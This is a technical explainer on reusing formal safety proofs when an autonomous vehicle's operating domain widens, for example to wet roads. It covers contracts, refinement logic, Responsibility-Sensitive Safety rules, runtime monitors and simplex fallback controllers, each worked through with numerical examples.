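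A refinement can satisfy the rule and still be useless. *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) gives the example of a component that assumes x ≥ 0 and guarantees z = 2x, in a system where x is always at least 2. A supplier refines the contract to assume only x ≥ −5 and to guarantee both z = 2x and x < 1. The refined component assumes less and guarantees more, but its guarantee restricts its own input, so it cannot run in this system. It meets the old contract there only because it has no behaviours that could violate it. A perception module that guaranteed the absence of fog would have the same defect. Yu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the guarantee to allow every input that the assumption permits.

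### Rain in a chain of three components

One example is a car with three components. Perception guarantees to report every stationary obstacle from a certain distance. The planner keeps to a speed limit and commands full braking as soon as it receives a report. The brakes guarantee a minimum deceleration b. Ignoring reaction times, the planner needs a warning distance of v²/(2b) at speed v.

| At 20 m/s | Dry | Rain |
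|---|---|---|
| Warning distance that perception guarantees | 60 m | 35 m |
| Deceleration that the brakes guarantee | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Warning distance that the planner needs | 25 m | 50 m |

In rain, the planner needs 15 metres more than the 35 metres that perception guarantees. Neither the shorter perception range nor the longer braking distance would cause this gap alone, since 35 metres is enough for braking on a dry road and 60 metres is enough on a wet one. A team that examined the two changes separately could miss the problem, but comparing perception's guarantee with the planner's assumption reveals it immediately.

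The developer has to establish the rain figures for perception and the brakes in any case, and can then close the gap in two ways. One is to improve perception until it guarantees 50 metres in rain, which requires new evidence about perception only. The other is to cap the speed at √(2 × 4 × 35), or about 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), which changes only the planner's contract. If the planner's proof leaves speed, braking rate and warning distance as symbols, the developer only has to substitute the new numbers. Proofs about steering or battery control stay valid either way if their own assumptions still hold.

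The rain may also start during a drive, and proofs for dry and wet roads do not automatically cover the transition. Here they can be extended to cover it, because perception detects obstacles from farther away than a dry road requires. Suppose the rain starts while the car is travelling at 20 m/s and perception has reported no obstacle, so the next 60 metres must be free of stationary obstacles. Slowing to 16.7 m/s takes 15 metres on the wet road. That leaves 45 metres known to be clear, and the car needs only 35 to stop. The car covers the extra 10 metres in half a second at 20 m/s, so the system needs one more contract, which requires a sensor to detect rain within that time.

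### How a weakened guarantee spreads

The speed cap also weakens the guarantee given to any component that relies on the car's speed. Suppose the component that merges onto motorways assumes that the car can reach 18 m/s. It can no longer guarantee a safe merge in rain, so the route planner has to avoid motorways, and the guaranteed arrival time gets later. The weaker perception guarantee has therefore changed the contracts for merging and route planning too. The changes stop at any component whose assumptions still hold. If merging required only 16 m/s, the route planner's contract would not have changed.

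When components influence each other in a loop, a change to one can end up affecting that same component again. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, AIT SI and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that automates the resulting adjustments. It calculates the largest disturbance that one component tolerates and converts it into a limit on its neighbour's state. It then calculates what the neighbour tolerates under this tighter limit, converts that into a limit on the first component, and repeats until neither limit changes. If the algorithm stops, the contracts together ensure all the original requirements.

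Suppose two machines each halve their own deviation from normal at every step and then receive 0.4 times the other's deviation. Both start close to zero. The first must stay within 2 and the second within 3. Halving brings the first machine's deviation to 1 or less, so it can tolerate a disturbance of up to 1. The second machine's limit must therefore drop from 3 to 1/0.4 = 2.5. Under that limit, the second can tolerate a disturbance of up to 1.25, which would allow the first to deviate by about 3.1. The first must already stay within 2, so neither limit needs to be tightened further and the negotiation ends.

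Now suppose that widening the domain changes only the connection between the two machines, so that the first receives 0.8 times the second's deviation instead of 0.4. The second must stay within 1.25, which forces the first down to 1.56, which in turn forces the second down to 0.98. Each round tightens both limits by about 22%, so they shrink towards zero. No pair of contracts can work, because small deviations in the combined system now grow by up to 7% per step.

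### Passing safety from one model to another

Contracts compare components, while refinement between models can compare complete systems. Prebet and Platzer work in differential refinement logic, which extends the logic of the skydiver example with statements of the form α ≤ β. Such a statement means that every state program α can reach from the current state is one that program β can reach too. Their central axiom is

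α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ),

where [β]φ means that φ holds after every run of β. If the more permissive model β is always safe, so is the more restricted model α.

This is the formal version of the earlier rule about narrower domains. The axiom does not apply to widening, because the new model has runs that the old one lacks. Prebet and Platzer acknowledge this restriction and suggest that future methods could isolate the new behaviours, so that only those would need a safety proof.

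The logic is already useful for other changes. A new piece of a program often refines the old piece only under some condition, such as a constant being nonnegative. In a local refinement, the developer proves that the new piece refines the old one under that condition, and that the condition holds whenever the program reaches that piece. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then automatically extends the result to the whole system.

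One case study covers ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. An earlier safety proof described the safe advisories with a formula that refers to all future moments. This formula is clear but takes too long to evaluate in an aircraft. A second formula splits the situation into cases and is quick to compute, but it is equivalent to the first only under certain simple conditions. Transferring the safety proof to the second formula took over 200 proof commands by hand and 16 with a local refinement. Both formulas describe the same safe advisories, so the refinement made the proof easier to transfer but did not extend it to new conditions.

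Some widening fits the axiom if the controller is made cautious enough to compensate. Prebet and Platzer start with a car whose controller reacts exactly when the remaining distance equals the braking distance. They replace it with a controller that may take up to T seconds to react but stops accelerating earlier, using the same reaction allowance as in the train protocol. Apart from an added clock, every run of the new system is also a run of the old one, so the old proof carries over. The developer only has to prove that the new threshold is stricter and that the car cannot pass the old one within T seconds. A more cautious controller cannot compensate for wet brakes if the old model fixes the braking rate at 8 m/s², because that model contains no run in which the car brakes at 4 m/s².

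### From a proved envelope to a neural network

Refinement also makes it possible to divide a proof between the physics and a neural network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, do this with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a set of rules that specify which actions are safe in each state but leave the choice among them open. For a car that follows another, full braking is always allowed, and other accelerations are allowed only if the distance and speed meet certain conditions. The method has four steps:

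1. The developer proves in differential dynamic logic that any controller within the envelope keeps the system safe for unlimited time. The proof provides an invariant.
2. An existing tool, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions.
3. A verifier checks that for every state in the invariant, the network's output satisfies this formula. The check concerns single inputs and involves no motion.
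4. If the check succeeds, the network refines the envelope, and the guarantee for unlimited time carries over to it.

The formulas usually contain products of variables, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues therefore split each query into linear ones and recheck possible counterexamples against the exact formula. For an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, their method produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

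The benchmark covered eight networks, one for each previous advisory, against intruders in level flight. Verification showed that two were safe, each in less than half an hour. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network first advises a climb and then a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The largest networks had 270 ReLUs, so the method is practical for small controllers but not for large perception networks.

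Which half of the proof the developer has to redo depends on what changes:

| Change | Envelope proof | Network check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Remains valid | Needed for all states |
| More actions permitted in the same states | Needed again | Remains valid |
| More states, with all old actions still permitted | Needed again | Needed only for the added states |
| Weaker brakes, so that fewer actions are safe | Needed again | Needed for all states where the rules became stricter |

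When the envelope grows, the developer therefore has to redo the proof about the physics but can keep the network's results for the old states. Adding rain to the domain usually narrows the envelope, however, and then both the physics proof and the network's results need work. At 10 m/s and 13 metres from a stationary obstacle, a car can still accelerate briefly on a dry road, where it needs 6.25 metres to stop. On a wet road it needs 12.5 metres, so a controller that acts every tenth of a second must brake immediately. A network that satisfied the dry-road envelope may not brake that soon. If the physics proof leaves the braking rate as a symbol, updating it only requires substituting a number.

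### Circular assumptions

All these divisions depend on combining the parts correctly, which is harder when components rely on one another. Suppose perception guarantees its 35 metres in rain only at speeds up to 16.7 m/s, because faster motion blurs the images, and the planner guarantees to stay below 16.7 m/s only if perception provides its warnings. A car that drives at 25 m/s with blurred images violates neither contract, since both assumptions are false. Widening the domain to include rain can introduce this circular dependence, because in bright sunshine exposures may be short enough for perception's guarantee to hold at any speed the car can reach.

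The usual reply is to make the contracts refer to time. The planner guarantees that the car starts at rest and that, if perception's guarantee has held at all earlier steps, the car's speed at the current step is within the cap. The car is slow at the start, so perception works. The car is therefore still slow at the next step, so perception works there too, and the same follows for every later step by induction.

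Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, extend this reasoning to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. Under ordinary satisfaction, a component's guarantee holds for as long as its assumption has held. They prove that this suffices for a chain of components, because each component's guarantee ensures the next one's assumption up to the same moment. A feedback loop needs a stronger form of satisfaction, in which the guarantee lasts slightly longer than the assumption so that it can support the next stretch of time. They also give conditions under which ordinary satisfaction implies the stronger form.

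*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces induction over time back to Misra and Chandy in 1981. It includes time in the components' invariants, so the developer does not have to choose an order in which to break the circular reasoning. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) proves a circular rule for components with random behaviour and uncertain parameters. The rule's conclusion covers only the parameter values that all of its premises cover, so widening one component's range does not extend the system's guarantee until the other proofs also cover the new values.

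### Shared causes

Fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Suppose each sensor misses one obstacle in 2,000 in clear air and one in 20 in fog, and that it is foggy 1% of the time. On average, each sensor misses about one obstacle in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both sensors would miss the same obstacle about once in a million. But even if fog is the only link between their failures, both miss about one obstacle in 40,000 overall, and one in 400 in fog. Each sensor's average is correct, but multiplying the two averages is a mistake because the failures are not independent. The warehouse robot's trips were different, because each trip's guarantee held wherever the previous trip had ended.

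Contracts without probabilities involve no multiplication, but they can still share an assumption. If both sensors' contracts assume clear air, neither guarantee holds in fog, and the second sensor can't be relied on as a backup.

One approach is to fix the conditions before reasoning about the components, much as proofs of driving rules can treat one traffic scenario at a time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* builds a separate probabilistic model of perception for each environmental condition, using sensor readings recorded in each condition and system state. It then combines each model with the controller and the vehicle's motion to calculate the risk in that condition. The paper treats perception as one component, but a developer could apply the same idea to the two sensors by using the fog figure of one in 20 for both and multiplying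 to get one in 400. Widening the domain also becomes more orderly, because a new condition adds a model without changing the old ones.

The method can account only for causes that somebody has listed and collected data on. Fog varies in density, for example, and a dense patch can make both sensors fail together more often than the average for fog suggests. If the developer cannot rule this out, they have to assume, to be safe, that one sensor may fail whenever the other does. Both sensors could then miss the same obstacle up to one time in 20 in fog, so the second sensor adds nothing to the guarantee.

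### Components without a precise specification

A brake's contract can state a deceleration, but nobody can specify exactly which images show a pedestrian, so an engineer cannot prove that a perception network recognises pedestrians. *Perception contracts* avoid this problem, much as the taxiway example did, by limiting the error in the network's estimates. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract must allow every estimate that the real perception module produces, at least in part of the environment, and the system must remain within its invariant whichever allowed estimates occur. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing.

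Suppose the proof about a lane-keeping car's controller holds if the error in the car's estimated position is at most 0.5 metres, and the error in clear weather is at most 0.2 metres. Under this contract, the developer can check whether the proof still applies in rain by comparing the maximum error in rain with the 0.5-metre limit. If the maximum rises to 0.4 metres and the car steers as before, the proof needs no change. If it rises to 0.6 metres, the developer has to improve perception or find a controller that tolerates larger errors.

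The number for perception still comes from data, and the system's guarantee depends on that number being right. If the rain in the data was lighter than the rain on the road, the contract may be false even though every proof based on it remains correct. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) includes this uncertainty in the guarantee. It models the vision-based system with ranges of probabilities instead of exact values, and proposes a nested probabilistic guarantee that covers both the safety of the model and its fit to the place of deployment. A developer who moves the system to a rainier city would have to check the model again against local data, but could keep the safety analysis if the new data still fit within the ranges.

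## Proving driving rules one scenario at a time

Contracts can also apply between vehicles. No car can avoid every collision without some cooperation from other drivers, so a safety proof has to assume something about how they behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) states these assumptions as precise mathematical traffic rules that do not depend on how each car works inside. Researchers have adapted RSS to new road conditions and traffic situations, which makes it a good test of whether proofs can be extended step by step.

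Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, while working at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They point out that a car boxed in on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it, so they aim to guarantee only that a car never causes a crash.

They also argue that test drives alone cannot establish safety. To show statistically that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a developer would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to the planning software. A proved rule stays valid when the software changes, but the developer still has to ensure that the new software obeys it.

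### The following-distance rule

An RSS rule consists of a condition and a "proper response", which is a manoeuvre, usually braking. The condition depends only on current quantities, such as positions and speeds, so the car can check it at any moment. The proof shows that if the condition is true when the car begins the response, no collision follows. The car can make any manoeuvre until the condition is about to fail.

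The standard example is a car following another in the same lane. The gap between them must be greater than

max(0, v_r ρ + a_max ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)).

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the longest time the rear car can take to start braking.
- a_max is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time.
- b_min is the rate at which the rear car then brakes, set to the hardest braking that is still comfortable.
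- b_max is the hardest emergency braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Hasuo (2022) explains the proof in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates for the whole reaction time while the front car brakes as hard as it can. If b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. The formula covers both.

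Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a_max, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. The table uses these values for a dry road and halves the braking rates to illustrate a wet road. Both cars travel at 20 m/s.

| Road | b_min | b_max | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| Wet, with both braking rates halved | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 62.2 m |
| Wet, with only the rear car's rate halved | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 87.2 m |

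Halving b_max reduces the required gap by 25 metres, because it assumes that the front car cannot stop quickly either. That assumption fails if the front car has better tyres or reaches a dry patch, so a cautious developer would use the last row.

### New numbers and new scenarios

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved the following-distance rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They left the braking rates, acceleration and reaction time as symbols, so a developer can substitute wet-road values without a new proof.

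The substituted values must satisfy the theorem's conditions, including b_min < b_max. Suppose a developer adapts the dry-road rule to rain by lowering b_max to 3 m/s² but leaves b_min at 4 m/s². With the rear car at 20 m/s and the front car at 19 m/s, the formula then permits any gap. But if the front car brakes at 3 m/s², the rear car can get about 3.7 metres closer before it has braked enough to become the slower car. If the cars start 3 metres apart, they collide, although both behave as the rule assumes.

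The following-distance rule cannot cover two cars driving towards each other on a narrow road, whatever values are chosen. In that scenario both cars must brake, and the required gap is the sum of their reaction and braking distances. With the dry-road values and both cars at 20 m/s, the gap is about 118 metres. Strauss and Mitsch use a common template for the two scenarios, with blanks for the distance formula, the permitted driving, the proper response and the limits on the motion, but each scenario needs its own formulas and proof. Strauss and Mitsch also assume that a car stops and changes gear before it passes from one scenario to the other, so neither proof has to cover a switch while the car is moving.

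### A logic for joining manoeuvres

The original RSS rules only prevent collisions. A car that needs to stop on the hard shoulder must also get there, and it may remain trapped in its lane if it only keeps its distance from the car ahead. In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) extended RSS with rules that guarantee the car reaches its goal without colliding. For the proofs, they developed differential Floyd–Hoare logic (dFHL), which adds continuous motion to a classic method for proving programs correct.

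A statement in dFHL has the form

{A} α {B} : S.

Here A is a precondition, α is a program describing a manoeuvre, B is a postcondition and S is a safety condition. The statement means that if A is true at the start, then α finishes, B is true at the end and S is true throughout. For example, A could be that the car is at least v²/(2b_min) metres from its stopping point, and α could be "keep a constant speed, then brake at b_min". B would then be that the car is at rest at the stopping point, and S would be that it never passes that point.

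Two manoeuvres can be joined if the first ends in a state from which the second is safe. In symbols, if {A} α {B} : S and {B} β {C} : S both hold, then so does {A} α; β {C} : S, where α; β means "first α, then β". The braking car that met a wet patch would fail this test, because it arrived too fast for the wet-road proof to apply.

### The pull-over scenario

The main example for this logic is a car in lane 1 that has to stop at a set point on the hard shoulder, which is lane 3. There is one vehicle ahead of it in lane 1 and two more in lane 2. The car can merge between the two vehicles in lane 2 or behind both of them. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, describes how to derive a rule:

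1. Split the scenario into subscenarios. The car gets ready to merge, changes to lane 2, changes to the shoulder and stops. The first three have separate versions for the two places to merge.
2. Choose one or more proper responses for each subscenario.
3. Start from the final goal and work backwards. For each response, calculate a precondition under which the car safely achieves the subgoal and also satisfies the precondition of the next subscenario.
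4. Combine the resulting sequences into one rule.

*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) gives some of these preconditions for merging between the two vehicles. The last subscenario, stopping, requires the car to be on the shoulder with at least v²/(2b_min) metres left. With v at 10 m/s and b_min at 4 m/s², that is 12.5 metres.

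The change to the shoulder must preserve this distance, so its precondition includes the same requirement. The car must also be no faster than the vehicle ahead in lane 2 and keep the RSS distance from it. This version of the formula leaves out the reaction time, so that distance is 6.25 metres if both travel at 10 m/s. During the change to lane 2, the car must also keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in lane 1.

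A car can prepare to merge by accelerating past one vehicle or by slowing down to match another's speed. Each option has its own precondition for the whole sequence of manoeuvres. The final rule's condition is that at least one of these preconditions is true, and its proper response is to carry out a sequence whose precondition is true.

This structure makes some extensions easy. A developer can prove another sequence and add it as an alternative without changing the old proofs. If the road has an extra lane, the developer may only need to add a first manoeuvre that ends in the old precondition, provided that no new vehicle interferes with the later manoeuvres. A change at the end of the sequence has wider effects. If the stopping place were a short lay-by with an entrance at a fixed point, the last precondition would change, and the developer would have to recalculate all the earlier ones.

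In one simulation Hasuo describes, an ordinary controller without RSS cut in dangerously. With the original collision rule, it was safe but did not reach the shoulder. With the new rule, it braked, merged behind the other vehicle and stopped on the shoulder as intended. According to JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work, deriving a rule for a complex scenario takes a few weeks with the project's method and software.

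### Dropping an assumption

The pull-over proof assumes that all other vehicles keep a constant speed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption and so widens the operating domain in the strict sense. It combines the pull-over rule with the following-distance rule, which the car falls back on if another vehicle speeds up or brakes.

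The combination guarantees that if the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the car avoids collisions and reaches its stopping point. This follows directly from the old proof. The guarantee for the wider domain, where the others may change speed, is weaker because the car still avoids collisions but may not reach the stopping point. For this second guarantee, Eberhart and colleagues had to prove that whenever the car switches, it is in a state covered by the following-distance rule, and they had to add the assumption that vehicles behind the car do not run into it. Most of the reasoning came from the two existing proofs.

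### Intersections

In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) studied when a car turning right across oncoming traffic can safely respond to an oncoming vehicle by stopping as quickly as possible. The scenario is set in a country that drives on the left.

They modelled each vehicle's position, speed and reaction timer separately, and a program combined the six parts. The program marked as unsafe any situation where both vehicles are in the area where their paths cross. It then worked backwards, as in the pull-over scenario, to find a condition on the initial positions and speeds that rules these situations out. The researchers supplied a few simple facts to help the calculation, such as that the turning car's speed is never negative. It took a couple of minutes.

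They tested the condition on 2,916 combinations of initial positions and speeds, simulating each one eight times with different behavior from the oncoming driver. None of the 2,296 combinations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not, 558 led to a collision in at least one simulation, so the condition was seldom stricter than necessary in these tests.

The study reused the logic from the pull-over work but derived the intersection rule from scratch. The following-distance rule would not have worked in its place. Haydon and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a simulated car protected by a library of RSS rules still behaved dangerously at an intersection. They attribute this to the library essentially applying the following-distance rule there.

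The result is also limited to two vehicles that stay in their lanes, and it assumes that the oncoming driver brakes on seeing the other car in the crossing area. Accelerating out of the intersection instead would require deriving a separate condition.

### From a rule to a controller

A proved rule still has to be built into a working controller. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled one in Event-B, a method where developers start with a simple model and add detail in steps, proving each time that the new model refines the previous one. Their controller lets an unverified AI system drive as long as the RSS condition is safely met, and otherwise carries out the proper response.

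They give detailed models for the last two pull-over subscenarios, changing to the shoulder and stopping. The first model describes only the car's position and speed. The second adds the choice between the AI system and the verified response, and the third adds the exact timing of cruising and braking. For the stopping subscenario, they learned when the car has to switch to the verified response by trying to prove the second model correct. The AI system may continue only if the precondition would still be true after two more control cycles at full acceleration.

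The preconditions came directly from the earlier pull-over work. The three-step plan also worked for both subscenarios, but Kobayashi and colleagues chose not to reuse the models because the safety properties and relevant vehicles differed. They had to complete every proof by hand, since the tool's automatic provers worked poorly with the extension needed for real numbers. They do not report how long this took. Writing such proofs is probably the part of these studies that AI has since made easiest.

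### How far the list of rules can grow

In principle, new RSS rules can be added without invalidating the old ones. Hasuo proves that a car has no collision if, at every moment, it either satisfies the condition of some proved rule or is carrying out that rule's response, which it began while the condition was true. Each new rule gives the car more ways to comply. Hasuo describes the rules as irrevocable and expects them to remain useful for decades.

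Scenarios can overlap. Suppose a car turning right can avoid an oncoming vehicle only by accelerating out of the intersection, but another car has stopped just beyond the intersection. The rule for the oncoming vehicle requires acceleration, while the rule for the stopped car requires braking. Each proof covers only one other vehicle, so neither applies here, and the developer needs a third rule for the combination. The number of proofs can therefore grow much faster than the number of basic situations.

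Nobody has proved that any list of driving scenarios is complete. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to scenario-based safety tests for a similar reason, since a car that passes them may still fail in a slightly different scenario. An RSS proof avoids this problem within a scenario because it covers every combination of positions and speeds that meets the rule's condition, but somebody still has to think of the scenario. Hasuo acknowledges that the number of scenarios is huge and that the path to a comprehensive list might seem endless. The suggested compromise is to enforce the available rules wherever they apply and rely on the ordinary controller elsewhere, without a guarantee.

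The rules also depend on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly. If both cars in the dry-road example travel at 20 m/s but the sensors report 21 m/s for the front car, the calculated gap is 2.6 metres too short. A developer can add a margin for errors of known size, but not for a vehicle that the sensors miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat such failures separately. They propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them. That estimate would be too low in fog that impairs both systems.

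The remaining assumption is that others behave reasonably. The following-distance rule does not cover a front car that hits a fallen load and stops instantly. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the rear car would then need 59.1 metres to stop at its comfortable braking rate, but the rule requires a gap of only 34.1 metres, so it would hit the front car at about 14 m/s. If the rear car braked at 8 m/s², it would stop just in time, but the rule does not require it to brake that hard.

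Defenders of RSS reply that the rules assign responsibility for crashes but do not guarantee that none will happen. If everyone obeyed the rules, there would be no collisions in the scenarios they cover, so any collision there means that somebody broke a rule. Haydon and colleagues consider it realistic to assume compliance, because standards and safety software can enforce the rules for cars, while pedestrians only have to follow common-sense rules such as staying off motorways.

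This is a coherent answer to the objection that other drivers make mistakes, but it weakens the guarantee, because a passenger can be badly hurt in a crash for which the car was not to blame. The answer also does not help with missing scenarios. RSS has general principles for these, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor, but they are informal, and no theorem connects them to safety in situations nobody has modelled.

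Hasuo notes that reasonable values for parameters such as the expected braking rate depend on traffic laws and regional customs. If drivers in a new city brake harder than the rule assumes, a larger value of b_max restores the guarantee without a new proof. If drivers there often cut in at close range, the following-distance theorem remains true but applies less often, and the developer needs another rule for that situation.

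## Extending a verified system's domain step by step in deployment

Proving the theorem again is only part of releasing a verified system into a wider domain. When a car is moved to a new city, for example, the developer can quickly enter a larger braking rate into the following-distance rule, but also has to find out how hard drivers there brake and decide what the car should do if the figure is wrong. The table sets out a full release step for a verified car that has so far driven only on dry roads.

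| Step | Example: adding wet roads | What proof reuse saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the new assumption | The brakes achieve at least 4 m/s² instead of 8, and perception reports obstacles from 35 metres | Nothing |
| 2. Find the results that depended on the old one | Stopping distance, speed limit, merging | Much of the search, if contracts or a proof assistant record the dependencies |
| 3. Prove those results again | Substitute 4 for 8, or find a new invariant | Anything from almost all the work to none |
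| 4. Gather evidence that the world meets the new assumption | Brake tests and camera recordings in rain | Nothing |
| 5. Set up a monitor and a fallback | Measure grip, and stop the car if it is too low | Some of the work, because tools can derive a monitor from the new proof |
| 6. Release | Start with a few cars and count the monitor's alarms | Nothing |

The steps may not follow in this order. If brake tests show that worn tyres achieve only 3.5 m/s² in heavy rain, the developer has to change the assumption and revisit the proofs. If the proofs use a symbol for the braking rate, the developer enters the new value, and the gap the car needs at 20 m/s grows from 50 to about 57 metres. If an invariant contains the fixed value 4 m/s², the developer may have to search for a new invariant, so it is safer to measure the braking rate first.

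The second step can also miss assumptions that nobody wrote down, because contracts and proof assistants don't record them. Rain may violate one of these, such as the assumption that everything a laser scanner detects is solid.

### Whether the world model fits the new domain

No proof can show that its own world model is correct, because a proof of "if A, then S has property G" assumes A. Suppose wet roads allow braking at 4 m/s² in one city but only 3 m/s² in another. A proof that assumes at least 4 m/s² is valid in both cities, but its safety guarantee holds only in the first. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) says more generally that a safety proof applies to a real physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

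The developer could try to derive the braking rate from a more detailed model of tyres, water and asphalt, but that model would assume a certain tread depth and water depth, which somebody would have to measure. At some point the argument has to rely on observation, which gives weaker support than a proof would. If about 3,000 test stops all reach 4 m/s², the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 1,000 falls short, provided the tests are a random sample of the stops the cars will make. The theorem, however, requires the brakes to reach 4 m/s² every time.

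Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the world model overestimate the possible effects where feasible, so that it includes everything that can happen and probably more. The model doesn't have to be complete. If it assumes only that braking is at least 3 m/s², it doesn't have to describe water films, and tests can support that assumption more easily than one of at least 4 m/s². The lower figure makes the system more cautious, since the gap required at 20 m/s grows from 50 to about 67 metres. This margin also helps only with quantities in the model. An assumed braking rate, however low, does not cover water deep enough to stop the engine.

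*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, and that detect and correct deviations from their specification as they operate. This could automate part of the fourth step. However, a model's error measured on dry roads does not bound its error on wet ones, so the agent would still need experience of rain before the new guarantee could be relied on.

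### Monitors derived from the proof

Since evidence gathered before the release can't settle whether the assumption always holds, the system has to keep checking during operation. ModelPlex, the tool that turned control envelopes into formulas for neural networks, can also produce these checks. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains the method. The verified model is a loop, and its proof covers any number of repetitions. ModelPlex takes one repetition, α, and writes down the condition that α could have led from the previous measured state to the current one:

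⟨α⟩(x = x⁺).

Here x⁺ is the newly measured value, and ⟨α⟩φ means that at least one run of α ends with φ true. A theorem prover then simplifies the condition to plain arithmetic, which a computer can evaluate quickly.

For the system that halves x and then adds a disturbance of at most 1, ModelPlex derives a monitor that checks |x⁺ − x/2| ≤ 1, where x⁺ is the next value of x. As long as this holds at every step, the real system follows some run of the model, so the safety theorem covers it. If x goes from 2 to 2.2, the left side is 1.2 and the monitor raises an alarm. After the developer widens the domain to disturbances of up to 1.2 and repairs the proof, ModelPlex derives a new monitor with 1.2 in place of 1.

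The alarm comes after the assumption has failed, so the system needs enough margin to survive the failure. In this example, the old invariant kept |x| at 2 or below, and the unsafe states start at 3. A single disturbance of less than 2 therefore triggers the alarm before the system becomes unsafe, but a larger one may not. Similarly, a car might begin to brake 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, on a road that allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4. After a tenth of a second, its speed has dropped by 0.3 m/s instead of 0.4, and the monitor detects the violation, but the car still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The monitor would help here only if it tested the grip before the car depended on it.

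### Checking each manoeuvre before it starts

Matthias Althoff's research group has developed a different approach for cars, called online verification. The car calculates shortly before each manoeuvre whether that manoeuvre is safe. According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the calculation estimates all the positions that the car and other road users could occupy. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a decision-making system that pairs every planned trajectory with a fail-safe one. A verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory cannot lead to a collision with other road users, even if they behave in the worst way the assumptions allow.

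Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s on a wet road and plans half a second ahead. A parked van stands beside the lane, and somebody might step out from behind it. The car needs 5 metres to continue at the same speed for half a second and another 12.5 metres to stop, or 17.5 metres in all. When the van is 20 metres away, this plan passes the safety check. Half a second later the van is 15 metres away and the same plan fails, so the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous check. It brakes and stops 2.5 metres before the van, unless a slower plan passes in the meantime. On a dry road the car would need only 11.25 metres, and the plan would have passed the second check too.

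The developer no longer needs a theorem for each traffic scenario. When a car meets two vehicles whose separate rules require opposite responses, the program includes both vehicles in one calculation, so this method also avoids some of the difficulty with incomplete scenario lists. The developer still has to prove in advance that the program never leaves out a position that a road user could reach within the stated limits. Adding wet roads changes one of these limits.

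But the method depends on these limits, which are assumptions about the world. A fail-safe trajectory calculated for a dry road can't be relied on if rain starts a moment later. There may also be no acceptable plan, for example in a dense crowd where anybody might move in any direction, and then the car stays where it is.

### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex architecture also has a fallback, but it is a separate, simpler baseline controller. A decision module switches between this controller and the main one, which can be an unverified neural network. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), developers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the decision module returns control to the main controller once the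 system is safe and stable again.

For a car, the baseline controller could simply brake. Suppose the decision module runs every tenth of a second and the network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, full acceleration until the next check would close the gap by 2 metres and raise the speed to 20.2 m/s. On a wet road, the car would then need 51 metres to stop, so the decision module may leave the network in control only while the gap is more than about 53 metres. On a dry road, the minimum gap is 27.5 metres.

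The proof uses only one fact about the network, its maximum acceleration. Retraining the network for wet roads therefore requires no new proof, however many weights change. This removes what is probably the hardest part of many domain extensions. If the retrained network drives badly, the baseline controller takes over more often and the service gets worse, but the car remains safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same design to controllers built with large general-purpose models, and stresses that the two controllers do not need to be equally capable.

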